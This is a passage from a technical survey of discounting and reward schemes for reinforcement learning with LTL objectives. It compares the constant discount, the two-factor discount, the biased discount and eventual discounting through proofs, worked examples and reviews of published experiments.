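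Hasanbeig and colleagues concede that for some values of ν no γ below one works. They reply that their algorithm can use γ = 1 because it learns in episodes of limited length, and that Hahn and colleagues overlooked this. However, the earlier paper by Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening defines γ as less than one. To show that γ = 1 gives the correct action, Hasanbeig and colleagues compare the sums of the first n rewards for each action and let γ approach one. The ratio of the sum for left to the sum for right then tends to 1/(1 − ν), which is above 1 whenever right can fail.

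This comparison gives both actions the same number of accepting visits, although left needs three times as many steps to make them. But episodes in their algorithm end after a fixed number of steps unless the automaton fails first. In 300 steps, left makes 100 accepting visits, while right makes 300 if it succeeds, or 270 on average when ν = 0.1. The undiscounted total therefore still favours right, the risky action. Longer episodes do not change this, because the average reward per step is 1/3 for left and 0.9 for right. With γ = 1, the algorithm's value estimates also grow without bound in a rewarding loop, because it does not treat the cut-off as the end of the run.

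### How the constant discount performs in practice

In their 2020 paper, Hahn and colleagues call the constant discount "not technically correct" but say it usually works well in practice. They tested it with Q-learning on eleven benchmark problems, giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and using γ = 0.99999. To find good settings for this scheme and three others, they made 207,900 runs, which took more than 100 days of computing time.

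With the selected settings, the constant-discount scheme found a policy with the best satisfaction probability, or very close to it, on all eleven problems. It was slower on all of them than both the authors' original scheme, which rewards only reaching an added target state, and their scheme that discounts only at accepting transitions. On a grid problem with 75 product states, for example, it took about 21 seconds, while the original scheme took 1.6 seconds and the other took 0.5.

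In one of the eleven problems, Example 2 with p = 0.9, the agent's success is evidence against the scheme. At γ = 0.99999 the risky policy has a return of 90,000 and the certain one about 50,000, so an agent that maximised return would have chosen the risky policy. Hahn and colleagues conclude that Q-learning had not converged to the return-maximising policy. With γ this close to one, the correct values are very large and take a long time to learn. The agent succeeded because it had not finished optimising its reward, and better training could have made its behaviour worse.

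With a constant discount, the frequency error does not affect a finite task such as F a, because the automaton stays in an accepting state once the agent has reached a. Recurring tasks are more vulnerable. One such task is GF blue ∧ GF green, from Jackermeier and Abate, who chose a constant discount for efficiency. A robot must keep visiting both a blue and a green zone, so the frequency of accepting visits depends on how long each round trip takes. Suppose the robot could make a single dangerous crossing to a place where the round trip is half as long. With γ close enough to one, it would make the crossing even if it failed 49% of the time.

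## Two discount factors, one for accepting states and one for the rest

Under a single discount factor, a loop that visits an accepting state every second step loses as much return to discounting at the steps in between as at the visits. Bozkurt and colleagues remove most of the loss in between by discounting heavily at accepting states and lightly elsewhere. They released the scheme in 2019 and presented it at the robotics conference ICRA in 2020. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (Xuan and Wang, 2024) describes it as widely used.

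### The rewards and the two factors

| State | Reward | Discount on everything later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| Any other | 0 | γ |

Here γ_B is smaller than γ, and both are below one. If Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, then

Gₜ = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B Gₜ₊₁ at an accepting state

Gₜ = γ Gₜ₊₁ at any other state

We can again read a discount as a chance of stopping. Suppose the run stops with probability 1 − γ_B at each accepting state and with probability 1 − γ at every other state. The agent wins a prize of 1 if the run stops at an accepting state and nothing if it stops elsewhere. The expected prize equals the expected return, which is called the value of the starting state. The value is therefore the probability that the run stops at an accepting state.

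For this to be close to the satisfaction probability, a run that keeps visiting accepting states should almost always stop at one of them, so stops at other states must be rare compared with stops at accepting states. A run that eventually fails may visit accepting states for a while, but it should almost never stop at one, so stops at accepting states must be rare too.

Bozkurt and colleagues make γ_B a function of γ and require that

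(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1

Their theorem includes only this ratio condition, but the proof also lets γ_B tend to one. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) states both requirements. The second is needed because if γ_B stayed at 0.99 while γ approached one, the ratio would still tend to zero, but a run that made 20 accepting visits and then failed would keep a return of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18.

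One choice that meets both requirements is γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ), for which the ratio is √(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9999 this gives γ_B = 0.99, and with γ = 0.999999 it gives 0.999. Making 1 − γ_B ten times as large as 1 − γ would not work, because the ratio would stay at 0.1 however close both factors came to one.

### Why the value tends to the satisfaction probability

The proof fixes a memoryless policy and compares the value v(s) of a state s with P, the policy's satisfaction probability from s.

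1. **Bounds on the return.** Every return lies between 0 and 1, and Gₜ is never less than γGₜ₊₁. At non-accepting states the two are equal. At accepting states the discount is heavier, but the reward of 1 − γ_B at least makes up for the difference because Gₜ₊₁ is at most 1.
2. **Inside an accepting recurrent class.** Let s be an accepting state in such a class, and let N be the number of steps until the run next returns to s. The run returns with probability one. Applying step 1 to each of the N − 1 states in between gives v(s) ≥ 1 − γ_B + γ_B E[γᴺ⁻¹] v(s), where E stands for the expected value.
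3. **From a random gap to its mean.** Let n be the mean of N − 1, or 1 if the mean is smaller. It is finite because the class has finitely many states. By Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, E[γᴺ⁻¹] ≥ γⁿ. Solving for v(s) gives v(s) ≥ (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_Bγⁿ).
4. **The lower bound.** Since γⁿ ≥ 1 − n(1 − γ), it follows that

   v(s) ≥ 1/(1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) − n(1 − γ))

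   The ratio condition sends the middle term of the denominator to zero, and the last term vanishes as γ approaches one. The bound therefore tends to 1.
5. **The way there.** Now let s be any state. If a satisfying run needs m steps on average to reach an accepting state of a recurrent class, then by step 1 and Jensen's inequality its expected return is at least γᵐ v_min, where v_min is the smallest value among those accepting states.
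6. **Failing runs.** A failing run needs k steps on average to enter a recurrent class without accepting states, and it earns nothing after that. Even if every earlier step were an accepting visit, its expected return would be at most 1 − γ_Bᵏ. This tends to 0 as γ_B approaches one.
7. **Combination.** Weighting the two kinds of run by their probabilities gives

   γᵐ v_min P ≤ v(s) ≤ P + (1 − γ_Bᵏ)(1 − P)

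   Both ends tend to P, so v(s) does too.

Once the values are close enough to the satisfaction probabilities, a policy with the highest value is also one of the most likely to satisfy the specification. A finite product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference between their satisfaction probabilities. When every value is within half of that difference of the probability it approximates, no policy can have a higher value than one that is more likely to succeed. Every finite environment therefore has a correctness threshold below one, but its size depends on the environment. Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ below one because the equations for the values can have several solutions at γ = 1, as Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*.

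The proof needs finitely many states. It fails for the earlier random walk on an endless line, which is equally likely to step towards its starting point or away from it, when that point is the only accepting state. The walk keeps returning there, but its mean return time is infinite, so step 3 has no finite n. With γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ), the value of the starting point tends to 1/(1 + √2), about 0.41, as γ tends to 1, although the satisfaction probability is 1. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves a guarantee for a more general reward on the product, under an extra assumption, and describes guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem.

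### Why the ratio matters

The lower bound in step 4 depends on n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B), which compares the chance of stopping during a gap between accepting visits with the chance of stopping at a visit. Suppose there are n = 100 other steps between visits. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the chance of stopping is about 0.1% in the gap and 1% at the visit, so the bound is 0.91. With both factors at 0.99, the run will probably stop during the gap, and the bound falls to 0.01.

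For a loop with exactly n non-accepting steps between visits and no other accepting states, the formula in step 3 is exact. It gives these values, all for loops that are certain to satisfy the formula:

| γ_B | γ | (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) | n = 1 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.503 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.910 | 0.504 |
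| 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 0.999 | 0.99999999 | 0.00001 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.990 |

The first two rows show again that raising a single discount factor does not help. The third and fourth show that moving both factors closer to one does not help either if the ratio stays the same. A designer has to make the ratio small compared with 1/n, and n also depends on unknown transition probabilities. Unlike a single factor, some pair of factors will be good enough whatever n is.

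### The earlier examples again

In the choice between the slow, certain loop A and the fast loop B, which succeeds with probability α, A has one non-accepting step between visits. Counting from the first accepting visit as before, the values are

A: (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_Bγ)

B: α(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B) = α

With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, A has a value of about 0.999, so the agent chooses wrongly only if α is between 0.999 and 1, instead of between about one half and 1. The mistake lowers the probability of satisfaction by less than 0.1 percentage points. Raising γ now also shrinks the remaining error. Under the square-root choice, the agent prefers B when α is above 0.917 at γ = 0.99, above 0.990 at γ = 0.9999 and above 0.999 at γ = 0.999999.

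Hahn and colleagues included this choice, with α = 0.9, in their 2020 comparison. They treated their own scheme, which discounts only at accepting transitions, as equivalent to that of Bozkurt and colleagues because Q-learning adds a second discount anyway. They first picked the fastest settings whose estimated return was within 5% of the highest. Those settings did not reliably produce the certain policy, but other settings that were about equally fast did. The ranking of policies by value is correct here, so the failures came from the learning process, not the objective.

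The second factor does not change the effect of a one-off delay. In the earlier example, an early route succeeds with probability 0.9 and a certain route starts 100 steps later. The certain route still has the higher return only if γ¹⁰⁰ > 0.9. A γ of 0.99999 easily meets this condition, only because it is so close to one.

Transient accepting visits can even count for more than before. The charging robot shows how much:

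| Behaviour | Satisfaction probability | Value at γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | Value at γ_B = 0.99999, γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| Wandering | 0.9 | 0.896 | 0.900 |
| Direct, with oil in the corridor | 0 | 0.818 | 0.009 |

The direct and wandering policies now have almost the same value, as they should. But the policy on the oily floor, which always fails eventually, has a value of 0.818 at the first pair of factors, so an agent would prefer it to a policy that succeeds 80% of the time. This happens because the robot, once through the doorway, charges about a thousand times before it slides, while a γ_B of 0.99 in effect ends the run after about a hundred accepting visits on average.

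A single factor of 0.99999 handles the oil better, because the oily policy earns only about 2% of the direct policy's return. For a fixed γ, lowering γ_B improves the ratio but gives more credit to runs that fail late. To get both right, the designer has to bring γ_B close to one and γ much closer, as in the last column.

### What Bozkurt and colleagues tested

Bozkurt and colleagues ran Q-learning with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 on two grid worlds. In both, the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. They trained it for 100,000 episodes, gradually reducing the learning rate and the rate of random actions.

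In the first grid world, the robot has to reach a cell labelled a or b without ever entering an unsafe cell labelled c. Once it reaches a or b, it cannot leave that cell. The formula is (FG a ∨ FG b) ∧ G ¬c. Its automaton has 4 states and the product has 80. Each episode started in a random state and lasted 100 steps. From one corner, the shortest route to safety carries a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. The learned policy takes a longer route that succeeds with probability one.

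Bozkurt and colleagues also used the learned values to estimate the highest satisfaction probability from each cell. They compared these estimates with the true probabilities and repeated the experiment 100 times to measure the error after different numbers of episodes. They point out visible errors in two cells next to danger, where individual samples vary a great deal because the return is close to 1 with probability 0.8 and is 0 otherwise.

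This is a fair test of whether the agent gives up speed for safety and whether its values can be read as probabilities, but it hardly tests the ratio condition. Once the robot is in a safe cell and the automaton has made the right jump, every step visits an accepting state, so all successful loops visit accepting states equally often. A single discount factor of 0.99999 would also rank the policies correctly here.

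The nursery task is harder, with 940 product states and episodes of 1,000 steps. When the robot leaves the baby, it hits the wall with probability 0.1 and wakes the baby. If the baby stays asleep, the robot must go straight back to the charger without disturbing the adult. The learned policy reaches the baby with probability one while avoiding the adult's cell, returns to the charger if the baby is asleep, and takes the shortest path to the adult if the baby is awake. Bozkurt and colleagues show the policy for the four automaton states that the robot visited most, but they give no error figures for this task. They do not compare their scheme with a constant discount in either study.

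*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) reports an independent test of the algorithm on small problems with an adjustable transition probability p. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of learning a near-optimal policy grew exponentially as p fell. If p is unknown, there is therefore no way to tell when the learner has had enough samples.

### Variants with more than one accepting set or more than two factors

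In the nursery task, accepting visits can be many steps apart. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shortens such gaps by using an automaton with several accepting sets, as Hasanbeig and colleagues had done. If a robot has to keep visiting three base stations, each station gets its own accepting set, so the robot earns a reward at every station instead of one per completed round.

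The product that Hasanbeig and colleagues used did not record which sets the agent had visited in the current round. Cai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that starts in a middle cell and must keep visiting both of its neighbours. The product state in the middle is the same whichever neighbour the robot has just left, so a deterministic memoryless policy sends it to the same side every time. They add the list of unvisited sets to the automaton state, which lets such a policy alternate.

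Cai and colleagues use the rewards and discounts of Bozkurt and colleagues, with factors of 0.99 at accepting states and 0.9999 elsewhere. In training on the three-station task, their method converged faster than the version with a single accepting set. They also solved the task on grids of up to 40 × 40 cells, with 3,200 product states, and ran a similar patrol task in a simulated office. In the office, the learned policy avoided one corridor entirely because going through it carried a small risk of entering a forbidden room.

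Cai and colleagues state a theorem that the value tends to the probability of visiting an accepting set at least once, which is wrong as stated. If a run makes 20 accepting visits and then falls into a trap, it visits an accepting set with probability 1, but its value, 1 − γ_B²⁰, tends to zero as γ_B tends to 1. The error does not affect their method, because they also prove that every recurrent class in their product contains states from all the accepting sets or from none. A run therefore satisfies the formula exactly when it visits accepting states infinitely often, whichever sets they belong to, and the proof by Bozkurt and colleagues then shows that the value tends to the satisfaction probability.

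Bozkurt and colleagues extended the scheme to games, in which an opponent controls some of the moves. Büchi automata with jumps are unsuitable for games, so in the 2020 paper they returned to Rabin automata. For a single Rabin pair, they added a third factor, γ_C, at the states that a run may visit only finitely often. These states give no reward and have the heaviest discount, so a run that keeps visiting them is far more likely to stop there than at a rewarded state. In their experiments, γ_C was 0.99, γ_B was 0.9999 and γ was 0.999999. With several pairs, the method guarantees only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

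*Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a later version that covers every LTL formula. It uses a parity automaton, which gives each product state a number called a colour and accepts a run if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is odd. With κ colours, numbered from 0, a state of colour c has the discount factor 1 − ε^(κ − c), where ε is a small positive number, and a reward of ε^(κ − c) if c is odd. Two colours recover the original scheme with γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ). Each extra colour requires a discount factor much closer to one than the last. With seven colours and ε = 0.01, the factor for colour 0 is 1 − 10⁻¹⁴, which would make learning extremely slow. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore start with one colour and add others only when the task requires them.

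## Discounting only when an accepting state is visited

In the two-factor scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, γ must be very close to one because any discount between accepting visits penalises loops that take many steps to return to an accepting state. The simplest remedy is to set γ = 1 and discount only at accepting visits. Between 2018 and 2023 this idea appeared in three forms that all rank policies the same way: a chance of ending the run, a "biased" discount and "eventual" discounting.

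### Ending the run in a target state

In 2018, a year before the two-factor scheme appeared, Hahn and colleagues turned the Büchi condition into a reachability task, in which the agent maximizes the probability of reaching a target state. They add a target state to the product MDP and redirect each accepting transition to it with probability 1 − γ_B, leaving the transition unchanged otherwise. The agent earns a reward only for reaching the target. The environment doesn't have to change, since the learning software can end the run with probability 1 − γ_B at each accepting transition.

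With γ_B = 0.99, discounting works as if each accepting visit had a 1% chance of ending the run with a win. A run that keeps making accepting visits wins with probability one, however far apart they are. A run that makes 20 accepting visits and then falls into a trap wins with a probability of about 0.18. Ordinary discounting also amounts to a chance of stopping, but it applies at every step, including those on the way to an accepting state, rather than only at accepting visits.

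The reduction also allows algorithms that use no discounted reward to be applied to LTL tasks. Palasamudram and colleagues give one such algorithm for reachability and treat the conversion from LTL as well established. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities more precisely at each stage. With probability one, every policy it produces after some finite stage is optimal for reaching the target. If γ_B is high enough, such a policy is also among those most likely to satisfy the formula.

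### Paying a reward at every accepting visit

With the reward at the target and γ_B = 0.99, a successful run makes 100 accepting visits on average before the agent receives any reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (January 2020) changes the reward in two steps so that it comes earlier.

The first step keeps the random ending but gives a reward of 1 at every accepting visit. Each visit leads to the target with probability 1 − γ_B, and a run can reach the target only once. The probability of reaching it therefore equals 1 − γ_B times the expected number of accepting visits before the run ends. Since 1 − γ_B is the same for every policy, the new reward does not change the ranking of policies.

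The second step removes the random ending. A run that would make at least i + 1 accepting visits if it never ended reaches visit i + 1 with probability γ_Bⁱ. The expected total is therefore the same if the run never ends and the reward at that visit is γ_Bⁱ. The agent receives 1 at the first accepting visit, γ_B at the second, γ_B² at the third and so on, however many steps lie in between. This is the biased discount, which the paper summarises as "discount whenever you have earned a reward". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* generalises the idea by letting the reward at an accepting state depend in other ways on how many accepting visits the run has already made.

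Removing the random ending makes the return much less noisy. At γ_B = 0.99, on a run that is certain to succeed, the number of accepting visits before a random ending has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 99.5, while the biased return is always exactly 100.

In 2020, Hahn and colleagues compared all three rewards on eleven problems. When they chose settings by estimated return, the policies fell short of the best satisfaction probability on six problems with the reward at the target, seven with a reward of 1 per visit and a random ending, and two with the biased discount. They credit the biased discount's lower variance for its advantage over the reward at the target. Among settings that produced policies at or near the best satisfaction probability, the reward at the target was faster than the biased discount on seven problems and slower on four. The biggest difference was on a grid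 with random wind, where the biased discount took 4 seconds and the reward at the target took 52.

### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues define eventual discounting, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 at each accepting state, and the discount factor is γ_B at accepting states and 1 at all others. The rewards along a run are therefore worth 1, γ_B, γ_B² and so on, as under the biased discount.

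*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) describes eventual discounting as a common approach and uses the resulting value as a constraint on an agent that also maximises an ordinary reward. Jackermeier and Abate define eventual discounting so that the first accepting visit is worth γ_B rather than 1. This multiplies every return by γ_B, which does not change the ranking of policies.

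### One formula for all three

Let N be the number of accepting visits on a run, which is infinite if the run satisfies the formula. Under the biased discount or eventual discounting, the run's return is

1 + γ_B + γ_B² + … + γ_B^(N−1) = (1 − γ_B^N)/(1 − γ_B)

where γ_B^N is zero if N is infinite. Multiplying by 1 − γ_B and taking the expected value gives

value = E[1 − γ_B^N]

The reachability task has the same value. A run with N accepting visits misses the target only if none of those visits leads there, which happens with probability γ_B^N. The run therefore reaches the target with probability 1 − γ_B^N.

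The value splits into two parts. Every successful run contributes 1, because N is infinite. If P is the policy's satisfaction probability, then

value = P + (1 − P) × E[1 − γ_B^N | the run fails]

The second term is a credit for transient accepting visits, and it is never negative, so the value is never below the satisfaction probability. The value no longer depends on the time of the first accepting visit or the gaps between visits, which leaves this credit as the only error.

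Part of this was already in the proof by Bozkurt and colleagues. They note that replacing γ by 1 can only raise a run's return, so the return is at most 1 − γ_B^N. Without a discount between visits, the return equals this bound.

The earlier examples now have these values:

| Behaviour | Satisfaction probability | Value at γ_B = 0.5 | Value at γ_B = 0.99 | Value at γ_B = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
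| Route C: 20 accepting visits, then a trap | 0 | 0.999999 | 0.182 | 0.002 |
| Route D: accepting loop after 100 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Early route: accepting loop with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Late route: certain loop, 100 steps later | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action A: certain loop, a visit every 2 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action B: fast loop with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
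| Charging robot, direct or wandering | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Charging robot, direct, with oil in the corridor | 0 | 0.899 | 0.819 | 0.082 |

Only route C and the robot on the oily floor have values that differ from their satisfaction probabilities, because only they have runs that visit an accepting state and later fail. At γ_B = 0.99, the oily floor has a value of 0.819, which still misleads the agent. This value is almost the same as under the two-factor scheme, because the error there came from the transient accepting visits rather than from discounting between them.

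The formula does not require a finite number of states. It gives the correct value of 1 for every γ_B in the symmetric random walk on an infinite line, where the two-factor scheme fails.

### When success can be certain, every γ_B works

If some policy satisfies the specification with probability one, then so does every policy with the highest value, for any γ_B strictly between 0 and 1.

1. No value can exceed 1, because 1 − γ_B^N never does.
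2. A policy that satisfies the formula with probability one makes infinitely many accepting visits with probability one, so its value is 1. The highest value is therefore 1.
3. Any other policy with a value of 1 must have E[γ_B^N] = 0.
4. Since γ_B^N is never negative, its average can be zero only if γ_B^N is zero with probability one. For γ_B above zero, this means that N is infinite with probability one, so the policy also satisfies the formula with probability one.

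Hahn and colleagues use recurrent classes to reach the same conclusion. If a memoryless policy reaches the target with probability one, the run cannot enter a recurrent class that has no accepting transitions, because it could never reach the target from there.

This guarantee is much stronger than that of ordinary discounting, where any fixed discount factor leads to the wrong choice between A and B for some success probability of B. Without discounting between visits to accepting states, A has the higher value however close B's success probability is to 1.

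However, the guarantee applies only to policies with exactly the highest value. At γ_B = 0.5, route C always fails but has a value within a millionth of route D's. A learner with even a small estimation error could easily choose C.

Hahn and colleagues found this in their "deferred" model, which offers a choice like the one between routes C and D. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at different values of γ_B and averaged five runs for each. At low values of γ_B, the estimated values of the two actions were equal. The group's software tool, Mungojerrie, chooses at random between actions with equal values, so the policy succeeded with probability 0.5. Once γ_B was close enough to 1 for the estimates to differ, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. Hahn and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the theorem, since the correct action has the higher true value at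 all these settings of γ_B.

### When the best probability is below one

The proof relies on the fact that a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 1 has the highest possible value. If even the best policy sometimes fails, a worse policy may have a higher value because it collects reward on runs that eventually fail.

Suppose an agent must choose between route C, with value 1 − γ_B²⁰, and the early route, with value 0.9. Route C has the higher value when γ_B²⁰ is below 0.1, which happens when γ_B is below about 0.891. At γ_B = 0.5, an agent with perfect knowledge of both routes would choose the one that always fails over the one that succeeds nine times in ten. If route C made 1,000 accepting visits before the trap, γ_B would have to exceed 0.9977 for the agent to choose the early route.

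The agent can also make this error when both policies have a good chance of success. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability 0.8 and, in the runs that fail, makes 100 accepting visits before failing. At γ_B = 0.99 its value is 0.927, so the agent prefers it to the early route. At γ_B = 0.999 its value falls to 0.819, and the agent correctly chooses the early route.

As γ_B approaches 1, γ_B^N also approaches 1 for every finite N, so the transient credit disappears. Every finite product therefore has a correctness threshold below 1, as in the two-factor scheme. The threshold depends on how many transient visits the policies make and on the satisfaction gap δ.

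Voloshin and colleagues warn that an infinite set of policies may have no such threshold, because it can contain failing policies with ever larger average numbers of accepting visits. They speculate that this problem is unavoidable for general LTL tasks without strong assumptions about the environment. No finite period of observation would distinguish all such policies from successful ones.

### What γ still does in a learning algorithm

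In their 2020 paper, Hahn and colleagues call a reward scheme faithful if a policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability, and effective if a learning algorithm finds such a policy quickly and reliably. Discounting at accepting visits makes the scheme faithful. But Q-learning normally also discounts at every step, because this makes its updates a contraction, meaning that any error in the estimated value of the next state shrinks as it passes back to the current one. Without this shrinking, Q-learning can settle on wrong values or diverge.

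Combining the two discounts gives the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. If the biased discount is ζ and the learner also discounts by γ at every step, later rewards are multiplied by ζγ after an accepting visit and by γ after any other step. With ζ = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, ζγ is about 0.98999. Hahn and colleagues conclude that γ_B = ζγ makes the reward faithful, while γ "simply provides contraction".

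Bozkurt and colleagues wrote γ_B as a function of γ, but Hahn and colleagues suggest that γ is instead a function of γ_B. A designer would therefore choose γ_B first and then a γ to suit it.

Blackwell optimality explains why such a γ exists. If every policy has a finite expected total reward, a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the undiscounted total. The biased discount meets this condition because it limits the total to at most 1/(1 − ζ). The result does not apply to a constant reward of 1 per accepting visit, because the total is then infinite for every policy that can succeed.

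With any γ below one, faster loops earn slightly more return, as in the two-factor scheme, so the guarantee for certain success no longer holds exactly.

### How new eventual discounting was

Voloshin and colleagues present eventual discounting as a drastic simplification of the schemes of Bozkurt and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues, which they describe as needing several discount factors with a complicated relationship between them. That description is fair, but *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, by Hahn and colleagues, had presented the same discount three years earlier as an improvement on Bozkurt and colleagues because it needs one parameter instead of two. Voloshin and colleagues cite Hahn only for the construction of automata.

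They do add a bound on how much satisfaction probability the agent can lose at any γ_B. Hahn and colleagues had given a threshold above which it loses none. They also apply the objective to continuous environments and combine it with a method for reusing experience. Because the automaton is fully known, the learner can work out, for each step it has taken in the environment, what would have happened from every other automaton state. An agent that has to visit a yellow zone and then a red one can thus practise reaching red before it has learned to reach yellow.

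The experiments cover two tasks in small grid worlds, two in a continuous plane and one in a driving simulator. The agents learned behaviour that looked right in all five, and reusing experience clearly sped up learning in all but the driving task. The experiments do not test the discount, because both the method and the baseline used eventual discounting.

Ending episodes too early can also bring the frequency error back. For policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the policy directly from the returns of sampled runs, Voloshin and colleagues add up rewards only until the end of an episode. N is then the number of accepting visits before the cut-off, and a faster loop makes more of them. With γ_B = 0.99 and episodes of 300 steps, A makes about 150 accepting visits and has a value of 0.78. B makes about 300 when it succeeds, so with α = 0.9 its value is 0.86 and the agent wrongly chooses B.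 With episodes of 1,000 steps, A has the higher value again, 0.99 compared with 0.90 for B. Episodes therefore have to be long enough for the slowest good loop to make many more than 1/(1 − γ_B) accepting visits.

### The cost of ignoring delay

If an objective applies no discount between visits to accepting states, the agent does not gain any return by reaching them sooner. Jackermeier and Abate illustrate this with the task F a. Eventual discounting gives the same return to every policy that is certain to reach a, whether it takes ten steps or ten million. The charging robot can likewise wander between charges without lowering its return. The LTL formula allows this behavior, but few designers would want it.

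The indifference also means that the values alone may not identify a successful policy. Hahn and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions that both return to it, only one of them through an accepting transition. Both actions have a value of 1, because the agent loses nothing by delaying the accepting transition once. But an agent that delays it every time fails, even though each of its choices has the highest possible value. Mungojerrie therefore chooses at random among all the best actions, so that the agent takes the accepting transition infinitely often with probability 1. Discounting between visits would instead give the accepting action a higher value than the other.

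Some recent work has returned to ordinary discounting for these reasons. Jackermeier and Abate, who discount every step, describe how to train their agents with eventual discounting instead, but leave the experiments to future work. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that an ordinary discount biases the objective and that the schemes of Hahn, Bozkurt and Voloshin correct this. They still train with a fixed γ because they find it gives a better training signal in practice.

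Abate and colleagues also measure success in a way that favours speed. For tasks that never end, they report the average number of accepting visits per episode. On a task of repeatedly visiting an orange and a grey zone, their agent averaged 24.1 visits, compared with 17.7 for Jackermeier and Abate's agent. If both agents continued these visits forever, eventual discounting would rate them equally.

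## How close to one the discount must be

Each scheme that discounts accepting visits finds a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the specification only if γ_B is high enough, and the two-factor scheme also needs γ to be much closer to one than γ_B is. For a finite product, it is easy to prove that suitable values exist but harder to determine how large they are. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot calculate them before learning starts, or even afterwards. All figures and examples below without a named source are original calculations.

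### The satisfaction gap

The proof for the two-factor scheme showed that every finite product has a correctness threshold, because it has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. The threshold depends partly on the satisfaction gap δ, the difference in satisfaction probability between the optimal policies and the best suboptimal ones.

The proof by Bozkurt and colleagues uses a stricter gap than the satisfaction gap δ. It uses the smallest non-zero difference in satisfaction probability between any two policies from any state. Suppose three policies succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.499. Then δ is 0.4, but the smallest difference is 0.001, so the proof requires every value to be accurate to half of that, or 0.0005. The stricter gap is adequate for an existence proof, but it would be a poor guide to choosing a discount factor, because the difference between the two worse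 policies does not affect which policy is best.

### Two bounds on γ_B

Suppose first that there is no discount between accepting visits. A policy's value then exceeds its satisfaction probability only because of transient accepting visits. Hahn and colleagues bound this excess with the inequality 1 − γ_Bᵏ ≤ k(1 − γ_B), which means that each visit adds at most 1 − γ_B to the chance of ending the run in the target state. Let f be the largest expected number of accepting visits before a run settles in a recurrent class, over all deterministic memoryless policies and starting states. If P\* is the best satisfaction probability, then

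value of any policy that is not among the best ≤ P\* − δ + (1 − γ_B)f

value of a best policy ≥ P\*

The best policies therefore have the highest values whenever

(1 − γ_B)f < δ

Voloshin and colleagues count the visits differently. Their m is the largest expected number of accepting visits on runs that fail. They prove that a return-maximising policy falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

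2m · ln(1/γ_B)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If this is less than δ, the loss must be zero.

The two bounds can be compared on a single choice between two routes. One route makes 20 accepting visits and then falls into a trap. The other makes no transient visits and succeeds with probability p. Here f = m = 20 and δ = p, and the exact condition for the right choice is 1 − γ_B²⁰ < p.

| Success probability p | Exact threshold for γ_B | From (1 − γ_B)f < δ | From 2m · ln(1/γ_B) < δ |
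|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.955 | 0.978 |
| 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.988 |
| 0.1 | 0.9947 | 0.9950 | 0.9975 |
| 0.01 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.99975 |

For small gaps, the condition of Hahn and colleagues is almost exact, while the bound of Voloshin and colleagues requires a γ_B about twice as close to one. Their bound includes a factor of 2 because it allows for an error in the value of both the best policy and the chosen one. Only the chosen policy's error matters, because a policy's value is never below its satisfaction probability. Without the factor of 2, the two conditions would nearly agree in this example.

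They can still differ elsewhere because f and m are averages over different runs. Suppose a policy fails once in a thousand runs, and makes 1,000 accepting visits before each failure but no transient visits in its other runs. It contributes 1,000 to m but only 1 to f. A policy that always succeeds may also pass through 1,000 accepting states before it settles. Those visits cannot mislead the agent and do not affect m, but they raise f to 1,000.

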